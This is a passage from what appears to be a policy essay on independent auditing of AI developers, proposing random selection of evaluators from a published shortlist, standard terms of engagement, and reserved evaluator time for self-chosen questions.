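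Letting someone else choose the evaluator would take a little longer. A developer could name four groups that meet its security requirements and let an outside body pick one at random. The developer could still leave its harshest critics off the list, so it would need to publish the list and its reasons for rejecting anyone who applied. Brundage and colleagues also call for standard terms of engagement, which would stop a company from seeking out an auditor who accepts weaker terms.

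Developers are likely to guard their control over scope most closely, because scope determines what outsiders get to see. They could start by letting the evaluator spend a fixed share of its time, perhaps a fifth, on questions it chooses itself. In a four-month project by six people, that would be nearly five person-months, enough to follow up an odd result that the contract didn't anticipate.
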